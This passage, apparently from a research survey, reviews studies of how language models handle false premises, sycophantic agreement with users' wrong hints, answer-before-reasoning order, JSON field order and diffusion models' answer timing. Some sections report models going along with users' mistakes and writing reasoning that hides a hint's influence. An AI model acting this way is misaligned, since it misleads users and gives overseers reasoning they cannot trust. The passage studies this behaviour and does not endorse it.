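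If this account is right, the opening words of a compliant response mostly reflect what was already determined inside the network. However, the evidence for this account is weaker than it appears.

A model like this processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In the Tesla example, the instructions about format and scope come after the false claim, so they can't affect the hidden states at the claim, whether or not the network has recognized an error. Of the additions, only the short sentence about the literature review could affect those states.

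Identical processing also doesn't show that the network detected the false claim while reading it. In both conditions, it might have detected the error only when composing a response. Comparing each claim with a true version, such as a Model S launch in 2012, would test whether these signals detect falsehood at all.

The two groups might separate in the middle layers simply because every prompt in one group contained a task and every prompt in the other lacked one, regardless of what the model was about to write. Qwen corrected another 157 premises both on their own and inside tasks. If the hidden states for these premises inside tasks resembled those for the corrected claims without tasks, that would be much better evidence that the middle layers encode a choice between correcting and complying.

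### Steering a model towards a correction

Changing the hidden states is a more direct test, and Chen and colleagues tried two ways of doing it. Correction Direction Steering uses 30 extra premises that are not in the benchmark. It subtracts the last token's hidden state with the task from its hidden state without the task, and averages the result:

$$d = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\left[h(\text{claim}_i \text{ alone}) - h(\text{claim}_i \text{ in a task})\right]$$

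The program scales $d$ to a fixed length and adds it at layer 11 each time the model produces a token.

Dynamic Payload Amplification doesn't need such examples. It finds the stretch of the prompt whose attention increases most from the early to the late layers, which is usually the false claim. It then averages those tokens' hidden states from near the end of the network and adds the result to the last token's hidden state at every generation step, which gives the claim more influence on each word.

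The researchers tested both methods on the 134 premises and checked for side effects with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, corrected | Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1-8B, corrected | Llama 3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 77.6% | 39.6% | 21.4% |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| Correction Direction Steering | 58.2% | 61.0% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
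| Dynamic Payload Amplification | 32.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

Qwen starts at 0% because the researchers chose these premises because Qwen had failed on them. Qwen's figures also count responses that express some doubt but still go along with the false claim, while Llama's count only full corrections. So the two models' rates aren't comparable, and 58.2% overstates how often Qwen plainly told the user about the error.

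Correction Direction Steering had the largest effect on Qwen but lowered its MMLU-Pro score by nearly 17 points. The apparent gains on that test should be treated with some caution because the scoring used only 233 questions. It also excluded responses that exceeded the length limit, so a method could raise its score by changing which responses counted.

In a small test on 20 premises, Correction Direction Steering led to corrections in 50% of cases, compared with 10% for a random direction of the same strength, so the effect depends on which direction is used. But because the direction represents the difference between having a task and having none, it may work by weakening the effect of the task instructions, including those that discourage comments. The published measures cover repetition, variety of wording and multiple-choice accuracy, but not whether the steered model still followed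 the user's other instructions.

### The cost of correcting too much

Chen and colleagues tested whether steering corrects false premises, but not whether it also makes a model "correct" true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that wrongly correcting true premises is a serious problem for other methods. Most of the methods they tested ask a model to look for false assumptions before it answers, and many list the assumptions and check each one. The methods that did best on questions with false premises tended to do worst on questions with true premises.

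The fact-checking step explains much of this. When Wang and colleagues asked models to judge individual presuppositions, the models rejected nearly all the false ones but also many true ones.

| Model and sources | Test set | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | Synthetic questions | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | Questions about cancer | 96.0% | 31.0% |
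| Qwen2.5-7B, no sources | Synthetic questions | 92.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no sources | Questions about cancer | 96.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning didn't solve the problem. Without outside sources, Gemini accepted 32.8% of the true presuppositions about cancer, but only 21.6% when it reasoned first. This drop resembles Qwen 3 8B's shift towards disagreement in the tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues.

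False alarms matter so much because most questions are sound. Wang and colleagues read 100 real questions from a collection of chatbot conversations and found a false premise in about 13 of them. Suppose each question has one presupposition and Gemini checks it as accurately as it did on the synthetic questions with web search. The share of its rejections that are correct would then be

$$\frac{0.13 \times 0.937}{0.13 \times 0.937 + 0.87 \times 0.237} \approx 37\%$$

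In other words, nearly two of every three corrections would be mistaken.

Wang and colleagues scored responses from 1 to 5 and combined the average scores for false-premise questions ($V_F$) and sound ones ($V_T$) in the same proportions:

$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

A method raises this score only if it loses less than $0.13/0.87 \approx 0.15$ points on sound questions for each point it gains on questions with false premises. None of the specialized methods managed this, and simply asking the model to answer scored highest.

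That ranking depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Reinforcing a myth about cancer treatment could do far more harm than questioning a true assumption. The proportion of false premises is uncertain, because a sample of 100 is compatible with a rate from about 8% to 21%. Wang and colleagues also expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law. Still, a correction rate measured only on false premises can't show whether a model has become more accurate or is just challenging premises more often. The on-device model that made up answers to 69.1% of false-premise questions was at the opposite extreme, refusing only 0.7% of 150 sound questions.

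### Do the opening words cause the acceptance?

Most of these studies judge whole responses, so they can't show whether a first sentence that accepts the false premise causes what follows. No known experiment fixes the opening of a response to a false-premise question and counts how often the model goes on to correct the premise.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) set the first token of answers to ordinary recall questions. A plausible but wrong token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) is closer to the problem of user error because it studies conversations in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a science question. In one, the user's grandmother has lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggests "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the answer to a question about the boundaries between tectonic plates. The model leans towards the correct answer,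 earthquakes and volcanoes, until its fifth sentence, where it mentions the tsunami and switches to the user's suggestion.

Duszenko tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and kept only questions that they usually answered correctly without such pressure. The experiment cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and let the model finish it 20 times. If $A_k$ is the share of these attempts that reach the correct answer after sentence $k$, the importance of that sentence is

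$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k) = A_{k-1} - A_k$$

A sentence that lowers the share by at least half is a "sycophantic anchor", which commits the model to agreeing with the user. In the Llama-based model, 87% of the responses that gave in to the user contained a sentence with an effect this large, compared with 13% of those that didn't. The anchors were most common 5–15% of the way through the reasoning.

This is good evidence that a model's own sentences can push it towards a user's mistake, because only the reasoning written so far changes while the conversation stays the same. It is less clear that they *commit* the model. The importance values in a response add up to $A_0 - A_T$, where $T$ is the number of sentences, and this sum can't exceed 1, so two anchors are enough to take a model from always right to always wrong. But Duszenko counted 1,462 anchors, and the percentages above imply that only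 about 140 responses contained any strong anchor. That is about ten per response, so the model must have repeatedly recovered between anchors.

Duszenko also argues that the prompt doesn't determine the agreement in advance. Probes trained to recognize anchors were right 55–68% of the time at the end of the prompt and 73–78% at the anchor itself, compared with 50% for guessing. In some models, a good part of the signal was therefore present before any reasoning. Sampling many answers from the prompt alone would show more directly how much the conversation determines the answer.

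A user's suggested answer also differs from a presupposition because the user states it openly, and the model can choose another option without first explaining that the question rests on a mistake.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with the matched prompts that Chen and colleagues built. They could take the Tesla request with its task instructions and prefill "That's an excellent question, but", the opening DeepSeek used just before it corrected the date. They could also take the request without the task and prefill "The public debut of the Tesla Model S". The results would show whether corrections depend more on the opening or on the prompt.

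## Is it better to give the reasoning before the answer?

If a model tends to defend whatever answer it gives first, it seems sensible to have it give the answer last. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the paper that made chain of thought popular. They put a few worked examples before each math problem, and large models solved many more problems when the examples included written reasoning. The reasoning might have helped only by making relevant knowledge easier to retrieve, so the researchers also tried putting it after the answer in the examples, which led the models to answer first and explain afterward. The models then did about as well as they had without reasoning.

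Write $x$ for the question, $d$ for everything else in the prompt, $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer. The two orders draw the answer from different distributions:

$$\text{reasoning-first: } p(a \mid x, d, r) \qquad\qquad \text{answer-first: } p(a \mid x, d)$$

An explanation that follows the answer comes too late to affect it.

In 2024, many chatbots claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, noticed that the wrong replies began with the verdict and gave the justification afterward. Claude answered the plain question correctly, but got it wrong when told to give the answer before the reasoning. Xie then tested both orders on four sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions.

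| Model | MMLU, answer-first → reasoning-first | TruthfulQA, answer-first → reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% → 86.0% | 83.4% → 82.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71.4% → 76.9% | 71.8% → 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.4% → 82.1% | 69.0% → 65.6% |

Reasoning first helped all three models on MMLU. On TruthfulQA it helped only Gemini. A fourth model, GPT-4o mini, also did slightly better on TruthfulQA when it answered first (63.6% against 61.3%). TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so these differences could be due to chance, but they don't show that reasoning first is always better.

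Two of Xie's examples show how each order can go wrong. Asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude answered "No" and then mentioned that Wole Soyinka won the literature prize in 1986. To reconcile this with its answer, it explained that the prize went to Soyinka and not to the country. When it reasoned first, it mentioned Soyinka before giving an answer, and then answered "Yes". Claude did better by answering first when asked when to watch out for vampires, because it immediately said that vampires aren't real. Reasoning first led it to discuss vampire folklore and then answer "at night".

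Later work has found much larger effects on problems that take several steps. Yu and colleagues, for instance, found that Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy when it had to answer before reasoning. Much of the work from 2026 looks at how a model comes to answer too early when nobody intended it.

### A prompt that gets in the way of reasoning

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, studied a single question. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but models often recommend walking.

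A ten-line prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to work through four steps: the situation, the task, the action and the result. With this prompt, it recommended driving in all 100 trials. Jo then tested the same four steps inside the prompt of a job-interview coaching app, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The model now got the question right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. (Extended thinking was off throughout.)

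Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which supposedly push the model to state its conclusion before it reasons. This may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. The full instruction is "Lead with specifics, not generalities", which concerns content more than order. The long prompt also told the model to act as a job candidate and to use 30–60 words for most answers, which left little room for four steps of reasoning. In the condition with no correct answers, none of the replies mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, so the useful reasoning seems to have been missing rather than late.

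With the other profile, seven replies did mention it, but only two of those recommended driving. The other five are closer to what Jo describes, because they stated the decisive fact and still didn't recommend driving.

Jo's best illustration comes from a separate manual test. The reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the user has to drive the car there, and ended by recommending driving. The reasoning contradicted the opening answer, so it can't be, as Jo describes it, a rationalization of an answer the model had already committed to. It is a fairly good retraction, although a user who read only the first line would have seen only the advice to walk.

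A much cleaner test would add one sentence to the ten-line prompt, telling the model to state its conclusion first, and change nothing else.

### The order of fields in structured output

Developers often have models reply in JSON, a text format that labels each value so that a program can find it. The order of the labels determines the order in which the model writes. Suppose a model has to work out the price of six $12 tickets with a quarter off. Here are two invented replies, the first with the reasoning before the answer and the second with the answer before the reasoning:

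```json
{
  "reason": "6 × 12 = 72, and a quarter off leaves 54.",
  "answer": 54
}
```

```json
{
  "answer": 72,
  "reason": "Six tickets at $12 each cost $72."
}
```

A program that looks up the "answer" field works the same wherever the field is, so a developer could swap the two fields without noticing any difference in the software. But the order affects the model considerably. If the reasoning comes first, the model has already written 72 and 54 by the time it reaches the answer, whereas in the answer-first version it has to produce the price immediately. If it gets the price wrong, the easiest explanation to write is one that leaves out the discount.

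Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this problem while comparing output formats in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. One task was to join the last letters of several words. They specified a "reason" field followed by an "answer" field, but in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put "answer" first in every reply. It did much worse there than when it wrote JSON in response to ordinary instructions.

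On classification tasks, JSON mode usually did about as well as free text and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was considerably more accurate in JSON mode at choosing a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helps by narrowing the possible answers.

Newer models can still lose accuracy when they reply in JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested four models on 100 difficult competition math problems. In one condition, the models reasoned freely. In another, they filled in a detailed JSON form with fields for their understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, the steps and the final answer. In the last, they reasoned freely and then put the result into JSON.

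| Model | Free reasoning | Reasoning inside the JSON form | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Fan attributes the losses to "premature serialization", meaning that a model has to fill in fields before it has finished reasoning. Postponing the JSON recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. Fan thinks only a model with capacity to spare can reason and fill in fields at the same time.

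The detailed form puts the final answer in the last field, so this result isn't about answering too early. Haiku's main problem was that about half its replies hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, often before reaching an answer. Raising the limit to 8,192 increased its accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%.

The length limit doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's loss, because none of its replies hit it and raising it barely helped. In another set of runs, GPT-4o mini scored 62.3% with free reasoning, 34.3% with the JSON form, and 53.7% when Fan asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. The longer instructions therefore account for only about 9 of the 28 points it lost with the JSON form.

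Fan also examined 81 cases in which a model solved a problem with free reasoning but failed with the form. The model had left out reasoning steps in 30 of them and answered prematurely in only six. Most of the others involved arithmetic errors or wrong approaches. The form may therefore cause failures by making the model cut its reasoning short or name an approach before it has tried anything.

A simpler output format gives better evidence about answering too early. When GPT-4o had to return JSON containing only the answer, its accuracy fell from 56% to 17%. Adding a field for reasoning raised it to 59%.

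The other three models did about as well with answer-only JSON as with free reasoning, or only slightly worse. Haiku scored 89.7%. This is probably because they wrote their reasoning before the JSON, which the instructions alone didn't prevent. When Fan used a stricter interface, forcing GPT-4o mini to submit its answer through a function call with no room for free text beforehand, the model solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% when it reasoned freely.

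The claim that strong models are unaffected is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the detailed form in another test, its score fell from 93% to 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan suspects that the service running the model had changed. That's possible, but a developer who relied on the original result would still have been hurt by the drop.

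### How can a justification help an answer that comes before it?

Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (*Post-Reasoning*, 2026) found that asking a model to justify its answer afterward often makes the answer slightly more accurate, even though the justification comes too late to affect it. They tested 13 models on nine sets of problems with thinking switched off, using one prompt that asked for the final answer immediately and another that also asked for a justification after it. Accuracy was higher when the prompt asked for a justification in 99 of the 117 combinations of model and problem set (84.62%).

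If the instruction did nothing, about half the combinations would improve by chance. Instead, 99 of 117 improved, which is hard to attribute to chance even though the combinations share models and problems and so aren't independent. Reasoning written before the answer doesn't explain the improvement, because in the ten open models the answer came first in at least 99.6% of replies, and its median position was almost the same under both prompts.

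The explanation is that the model reads the request for a justification, which is part of $d$, before it writes anything. The request can therefore influence the very first token, even though the justification itself, $r$, doesn't exist yet when the model answers.

Sin and colleagues suggest that requesting a justification changes how the network computes the answer. Later tokens draw on the hidden states at earlier ones, so a network can benefit from computing material for the justification while it is still producing the answer, and some of that material may also improve the answer. A less interesting possibility is that answers with justifications are more accurate than bare ones in the training text, and the request makes the model imitate the more accurate kind.

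To see whether the type of request matters, the researchers asked three of the models to follow their answer with a summary, a statement of confidence or a justification. The first row below is the average of the same models' published scores for answers alone.

| What follows the answer | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | GSM8K (grade-school math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.7% | 41.6% | 20.8% |
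| Summary | 32.6% | 43.5% | 20.2% |
| Confidence | 34.5% | 44.4% | 21.1% |
| Justification | 35.9% | 45.3% | 21.8% |

Asking for a justification did better on all three. But on MMLU-Pro, asking for only a summary produced about half the improvement, so part of the gain there did not come from reasoning.

Training provides further evidence that preparing to justify an answer can change it. Sin and colleagues had ten open models write justifications for the correct answers to about 3,500 math problems, then trained each model on its own justifications. They used the loss

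$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid x, a, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where $r_i$ is the $i$th token of the justification. No term rewards the model for predicting the answer $a$. Even so, the trained models gave more accurate immediate answers than the originals in 82 of 90 combinations. This is possible because the later tokens depend on the hidden states at the question and the answer, so training on the justification also changes how the network processes them. Including the answer in the loss made the results slightly worse in all nine comparisons the researchers ran.

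These results don't make answering first as good as reasoning first. The 84.62% figure comes from a comparison with a bare answer. The average relative improvement of 15.57% also sounds larger than it is, because many of the starting scores were very low. On one set of contest problems, Llama 3.1 8B went from 4.4% to 10.7%, a relative gain of more than 140% but only about six percentage points.

An appendix has the missing comparison. The researchers gave three commercial models the bare-answer prompt with thinking set to low, so that the models could reason before their visible reply. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5:

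| Problems | Bare answer | Answer, then justification | Thinking, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 8 (contest math) | 35.1% | 37.3% | 82.8% |
| GSM8K | 48.9% | 49.9% | 95.0% |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.7% | 59.9% | 78.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 60.9% | 70.6% | 85.4% |

On the two math sets, asking for a justification produced 2–5% of the improvement that thinking produced. On the other three sets it produced 22–40%, which is worth having if there is no time to think. GPT-5.4 Mini benefited much less. Asking it for a justification raised its score by 0.9 points on GPQA and lowered it by 1.2 on MMLU-Pro, while thinking first raised those scores by 21 and 24 points.

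(The table also makes it very unlikely that Haiku was answering immediately when it scored 89.7% with Fan's answer-only JSON. Fan's problems are harder than AMC 8, where its bare answers were right only 35% of the time.)

The last column also shows that the answer can come first in the visible reply without much harm if the model has already reasoned. But telling the model to answer immediately can also suppress that hidden reasoning. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B left its thinking block empty on 78% of the AMC 8 problems and scored 23.5%. When the prompt also asked for a justification, it scored 91.8%. Most of that gain presumably came from reasoning that the model wrote before the answer.

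### Arithmetic and knowledge

Reasoning first helps most when a model can work out the answer from the question. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, showed this by adding wrong hints, such as "I think the answer is B", to multiple-choice questions and counting how often Tulu-3-8B, an open model, switched to the hinted option. They used only questions that the model got right without a hint, both when it answered directly and when it reasoned first.

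The researchers tested the model before and after its final training stage, which used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The table shows how often the model followed the hint.

| Version of the model | Arithmetic, answering directly → reasoning first | Knowledge, answering directly → reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final stage | 79% → 19% | 88% → 63% |
| After the final stage | 90% → 1% | 96% → 65% |

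When the finished model answered directly, it followed the wrong hint nearly every time on both arithmetic and knowledge questions. When it reasoned first, it almost never followed the hint on arithmetic questions, but it still did so about two-thirds of the time on knowledge questions.

A likely reason is that the model can work out an arithmetic answer without using the hint. Each step uses numbers from the question or from an earlier step, so by the end the model has written down a result that contradicts the hint. Writing out the steps also lets the model carry out more dependent steps than it could in one forward pass.

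The answer to a knowledge question usually can't be derived from the question's wording. If someone asks which year a treaty dates from, the model has to recall the year, and writing several sentences first doesn't give it a new source of information. The claims in those sentences are recalled too, and the hint can influence which ones the model recalls. If the model already favors an answer before it starts reasoning, the reasoning may simply justify that answer.

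The written reasoning may also fail to show that a user's hint influenced the answer. Gupta and colleagues searched 109 pieces of reasoning in which Tulu-3 or another open model, OLMo-2, had given in to a hint on a knowledge question, and found none that referred to the hint. A reader would see an argument for the wrong option and could not tell that the user's hint had prompted it.

Reasoning can still help on knowledge questions. It lowered the finished model's rate from 96% to 65%. Recalling one fact can help a model recall another, as when the Nobel Prize categories led Claude to Soyinka.

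The distinction between deriving and recalling is probably too simple. Gupta and colleagues expected the results for questions whose answers a model can partly derive to fall between those for arithmetic and knowledge, but they didn't. The main comparison covers only one model, with 129 arithmetic cases and 111 knowledge cases across the two versions. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the two sets of questions differ in other ways, such as subject and style, that might contribute to it.

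Still, the same pattern appears in the other studies. Order matters a lot for contest math, word problems, tracking several changes in sequence, and questions like the one about the car wash, where the model has to account for an unstated requirement. It matters much less for classification and questions that mostly test recall, where reasoning first can occasionally lead a model to miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

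False premises often concern matters of record that a model can't derive from the question, such as whether a woman won a prize or when a car first went on sale. This may be partly why reasoning helped so little in the tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues. A model can reason at length about why the woman won the prize without ever checking whether she did. Putting the reasoning first would help more if the reasoning began with that check, or if the model could look up the answer.

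## Does the problem disappear if text need not be written left to right?

Masked diffusion language models can fill in the end of a response before the beginning, so they don't have to choose an answer first just because it appears first. But they can also commit to an answer before writing the reasoning that appears above it.

### Filling in a canvas of blanks

A masked diffusion model starts with the prompt and a canvas, which is a fixed number of positions that are all blank. It then repeats three steps:

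1. One forward pass produces probabilities for every blank at once. Each position can draw on the text to its right as well as to its left.
2. The program works out a confidence for each blank, usually the probability of its most likely token.
3. The program writes the most likely token into the blank with the highest confidence, or into several such blanks, and leaves the others for later passes.

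In symbols, the confidence at position $j$ is

$$c_j = \max_v \, p(x_j = v \mid \text{prompt, canvas so far})$$

where $v$ ranges over all possible tokens. In the standard procedure, the program never changes a token after placing it.

Take the invented example of six $12 tickets with a quarter off, where the user wants the answer first. After the model has placed the easy words, the rest might go like this:

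| Pass | Canvas |
|---|---|
| Earlier passes | Answer: ▢. 6 × 12 = ▢, and a quarter off leaves ▢. |
| Next | Answer: ▢. 6 × 12 = 72, and a quarter off leaves ▢. |
| Next | Answer: ▢. 6 × 12 = 72, and a quarter off leaves 54. |
| Last | Answer: 54. 6 × 12 = 72, and a quarter off leaves 54. |

The reader sees the answer first, although the model filled it in last. If the model had been most confident about the answer blank, it would have filled that one first, perhaps with 72, and then completed the reasoning around it.

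*HiLo-RD* (2026) describes the risk in terms of sets. Let $F_t$ be the set of all complete responses that agree with the tokens placed by step $t$. Then

$$F_{t+1} \subseteq F_t$$

so each new token can only rule responses out, and a wrong one may rule out all the correct ones. That is equally true of left-to-right generation. The difference is that a diffusion model's confidence, and not the position on the page, determines which tokens come first.

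### Asking for the answer first

Yu and colleagues compared three models on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and Math500, asking for the answer either before or after the reasoning. They also built a third set, ReasonOrderQA, in which the model must find a few numbers in a long passage and put them into a formula.

When the answer had to come first, the left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B lost between 22% and 67% of its accuracy in relative terms. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that its developers trained from scratch, lost at most 14%. Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from a left-to-right one, lost about 46% on GSM8K, which puts it between the other two. On the other sets it lost only 11% and 16%, much like LLaDA. (The paper is inconsistent about LLaDA. Its conclusion gives a maximum loss of 4%, and one of its tables gives 17%.)

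Yu and colleagues explain LLaDA's stability by how its confidence varies with difficulty. On ReasonOrderQA, its average confidence in the answer tokens fell from about 0.99 for the easiest formula to 0.55 for the hardest. Because LLaDA first fills the blanks where its confidence is highest, it fills in hard answers later. The table shows the average step, out of 256, at which LLaDA had filled in the whole answer.

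| Formula | Most confident blank first | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 |

Placing the answer later doesn't guarantee that it is correct. LLaDA solved only one of the 109 problems with the hardest formula, and it placed that answer earlier than the wrong ones.

Other filling orders give a better idea of how much the wait matters:

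| Model and order | Reasoning-first | Answer-first | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, most confident first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17.0% |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1% | 51.1% | 15.0% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68.0% |

LLaDA's relative loss was about the same with a random order, which takes no account of difficulty. A random order still usually leaves the answer until well after the start, so the main benefit may come from not having to place the answer immediately, whether or not it is hard. Even when LLaDA had to work from left to right, it lost much less than Qwen, so the two models must differ in other ways that matter here.

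Qwen was also by far the most accurate model when it could reason first, so LLaDA's advantage matters only when the answer has to come before the reasoning.

Yu and colleagues find that the advantage weakens under two conditions. One is when the answer is about as easy to predict as the material it depends on, so confidence is not a useful guide to which should be written first. With X + Y − Z, accuracy leveled off at about 55% by step 20. With (X + Y) × Z, where computing the answer is clearly harder than finding the numbers, accuracy rose from about 25% at step 20 to 35% at the end.

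The other condition is a long canvas. With 64 positions, the model's predictions included nearly all the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps. With 256 positions, this took 20 to 87 steps, and accuracy improved less afterward. This is a problem because harder problems need more room for reasoning.

These timings also suggest that LLaDA answered easy sums before reasoning through them, an exception to the claim that it reasons first. With X + Y − Z on the long canvas, it had placed its answer by about step 13, but its predictions for the list of numbers became accurate only around step 49.

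### Answers that become final too soon

In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied the ordinary case in which the answer appears at the end. They recorded when each token became final and compared the answer's timing with that of the middle reasoning token, in order of placement.

LLaDA-8B fixed its answer before most of its reasoning in 73.9% of responses on MATH-500, with a canvas of 512 positions. The answer typically became final 23% of the way through generation, while the midpoint of the reasoning came at 50%. The finished text looks like a normal chain of thought, but the model wrote much of it after fixing the answer.

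The researchers then restricted the order by letting the program fill only the 16 positions starting at the leftmost blank. This raised accuracy from 27.5% to 35.6% without further training.

On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the share of responses with an early answer from 15.9% to 24.5% and lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. Restricting the order raised accuracy to about the same level for both prompts (82.5% and 83.2%). For the prompt without the added sentence, the restriction corrected 59.5% of the errors in which the answer had come early but only 16.4% of the others.

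That pattern suggests that early answers cause errors, but the restriction changes the order of the entire response, not just when the answer appears. Varying the window from 1 to 128 positions also changed the timing of answers without clearly changing accuracy. A cleaner test would have to delay only the answer.

Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions and reserved one position for the answer letter. They kept that position blank until step 140 of 281. For comparison, they delayed a reasoning token that the model would otherwise have placed at about the same time as the answer.

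| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Answer delay compared with reasoning delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | +2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | +2.2 points |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | +13.9 points |

This is good evidence that fixing an answer too early can make it wrong, though the effect on the LLaDA models is small. Without a delay, LLaDA-8B filled the answer position after about six steps and was still right 87% of the time. Dream gained more partly because it had more errors to correct. Compared with no delay, waiting removed about a quarter of the errors in both LLaDA models and about a third in Dream.

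The answer may also be special because it influences the rest of the text more than most tokens do. Yeom and colleagues matched the two delays by timing but not by influence, and they suggest testing this by delaying other influential tokens.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One study concludes that diffusion models reason before answering even when asked to answer first, while the other finds that they often answer before reasoning even when the answer goes last. Their measurements of LLaDA-8B on competition math nearly agree, though. Yu and colleagues found that the answer became final at step 49 to 73 of 256, depending on difficulty, or 19–29% of the way through. Yeom and colleagues found that it became final 23% of the way through.

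LLaDA therefore seems to settle its answer at about the same time wherever the answer appears on the page, which would explain why changing the printed order had so little effect on its accuracy. But stable accuracy doesn't show whether the model reasons first in both cases or answers early in both.

Whether difficulty delays an answer depends heavily on the task. On the formulas in ReasonOrderQA, LLaDA's confidence in its answer drops sharply as the sums get harder, so it settles hard answers later. On MATH-500, its confidence drops only from 0.59 at the easiest level to 0.56 at the hardest, which does little to delay an answer. In Yeom and colleagues' tests, early answers became more common with difficulty, rising from 36.4% at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 92.2% at the hardest. This may be because harder problems need longer reasoning, so more of it is still blank when the answer becomes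 final.

Canvas length also matters. The next table shows, for each model on MATH-500, the share of its reasoning that it wrote after its answer and the gain in accuracy from the restricted order.

| Canvas | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 positions | 80%, +9.3 points | 84%, +13.0 points | 2%, +3.2 points |
| 512 positions | 77%, +8.1 points | 80%, +6.9 points | 2%, +2.4 points |
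| 768 positions | 46%, +1.2 points | not tested | not tested |
| 1,024 positions | 2%, +0.4 points | 6%, +4.9 points | 1%, +5.3 points |

For LLaDA-8B, the problem almost disappears on the longest canvas. On a short canvas, the model often committed to an answer early and then kept writing until it ran out of room. Yu and colleagues found, by contrast, that long canvases do harm, but their formulas need only a few words of working, so most of a long canvas is unnecessary, whereas a competition problem can need several hundred tokens. The best length probably depends on how much reasoning the problem needs, although neither study tested this directly.

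Dream doesn't fit the pattern, because the restriction helped even though the model wrote almost nothing after its answer at any length. At 1,024 positions, much of the gain came from 54 unrestricted responses that filled the whole canvas and were all wrong.

The third factor is the format of the answer. Dream usually fixed its answer 42% of the way through its free-form responses to MATH-500, but only 0.7% of the way through when a position was reserved for the answer letter. For LLaDA-8B, the figures were 23% and 2%. The questions also differed, so the reserved position may not explain the whole gap. Still, giving a diffusion model a form with an answer field could lead it to fill that field first.

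The order in which text is written may matter less when a task has no short answer. Restricting the order brought no measurable gain on two sets of programming problems, where the whole function is the answer.

(A technical setting can also change the result drastically. LLaDA's standard program holds back the tokens that mark the end of a response. When Yeom and colleagues turned this off, 90.8% of the GSM8K responses shrank to a bare answer, and accuracy fell from 75.6% to 52.8%.)

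### Turning tokens back into blanks

Filling in tokens in a better order makes a premature answer less likely, but it doesn't let the model revise one. Remasking makes revision possible by turning a token the model has already placed back into a blank.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Saber*, developed a version that needs no extra training. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It fills every blank where the model's confidence is at least as high as the average confidence of the earlier tokens when the program placed them.
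2. It runs the model on the fuller canvas and measures how far the confidence in each older token has fallen.
3. It blanks out the tokens with the largest falls. It always removes at least one, and removes more if it has just filled many blanks.

The fall in confidence for a token at position $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = c_j^{\,t-1} - c_j^{\,t}$$

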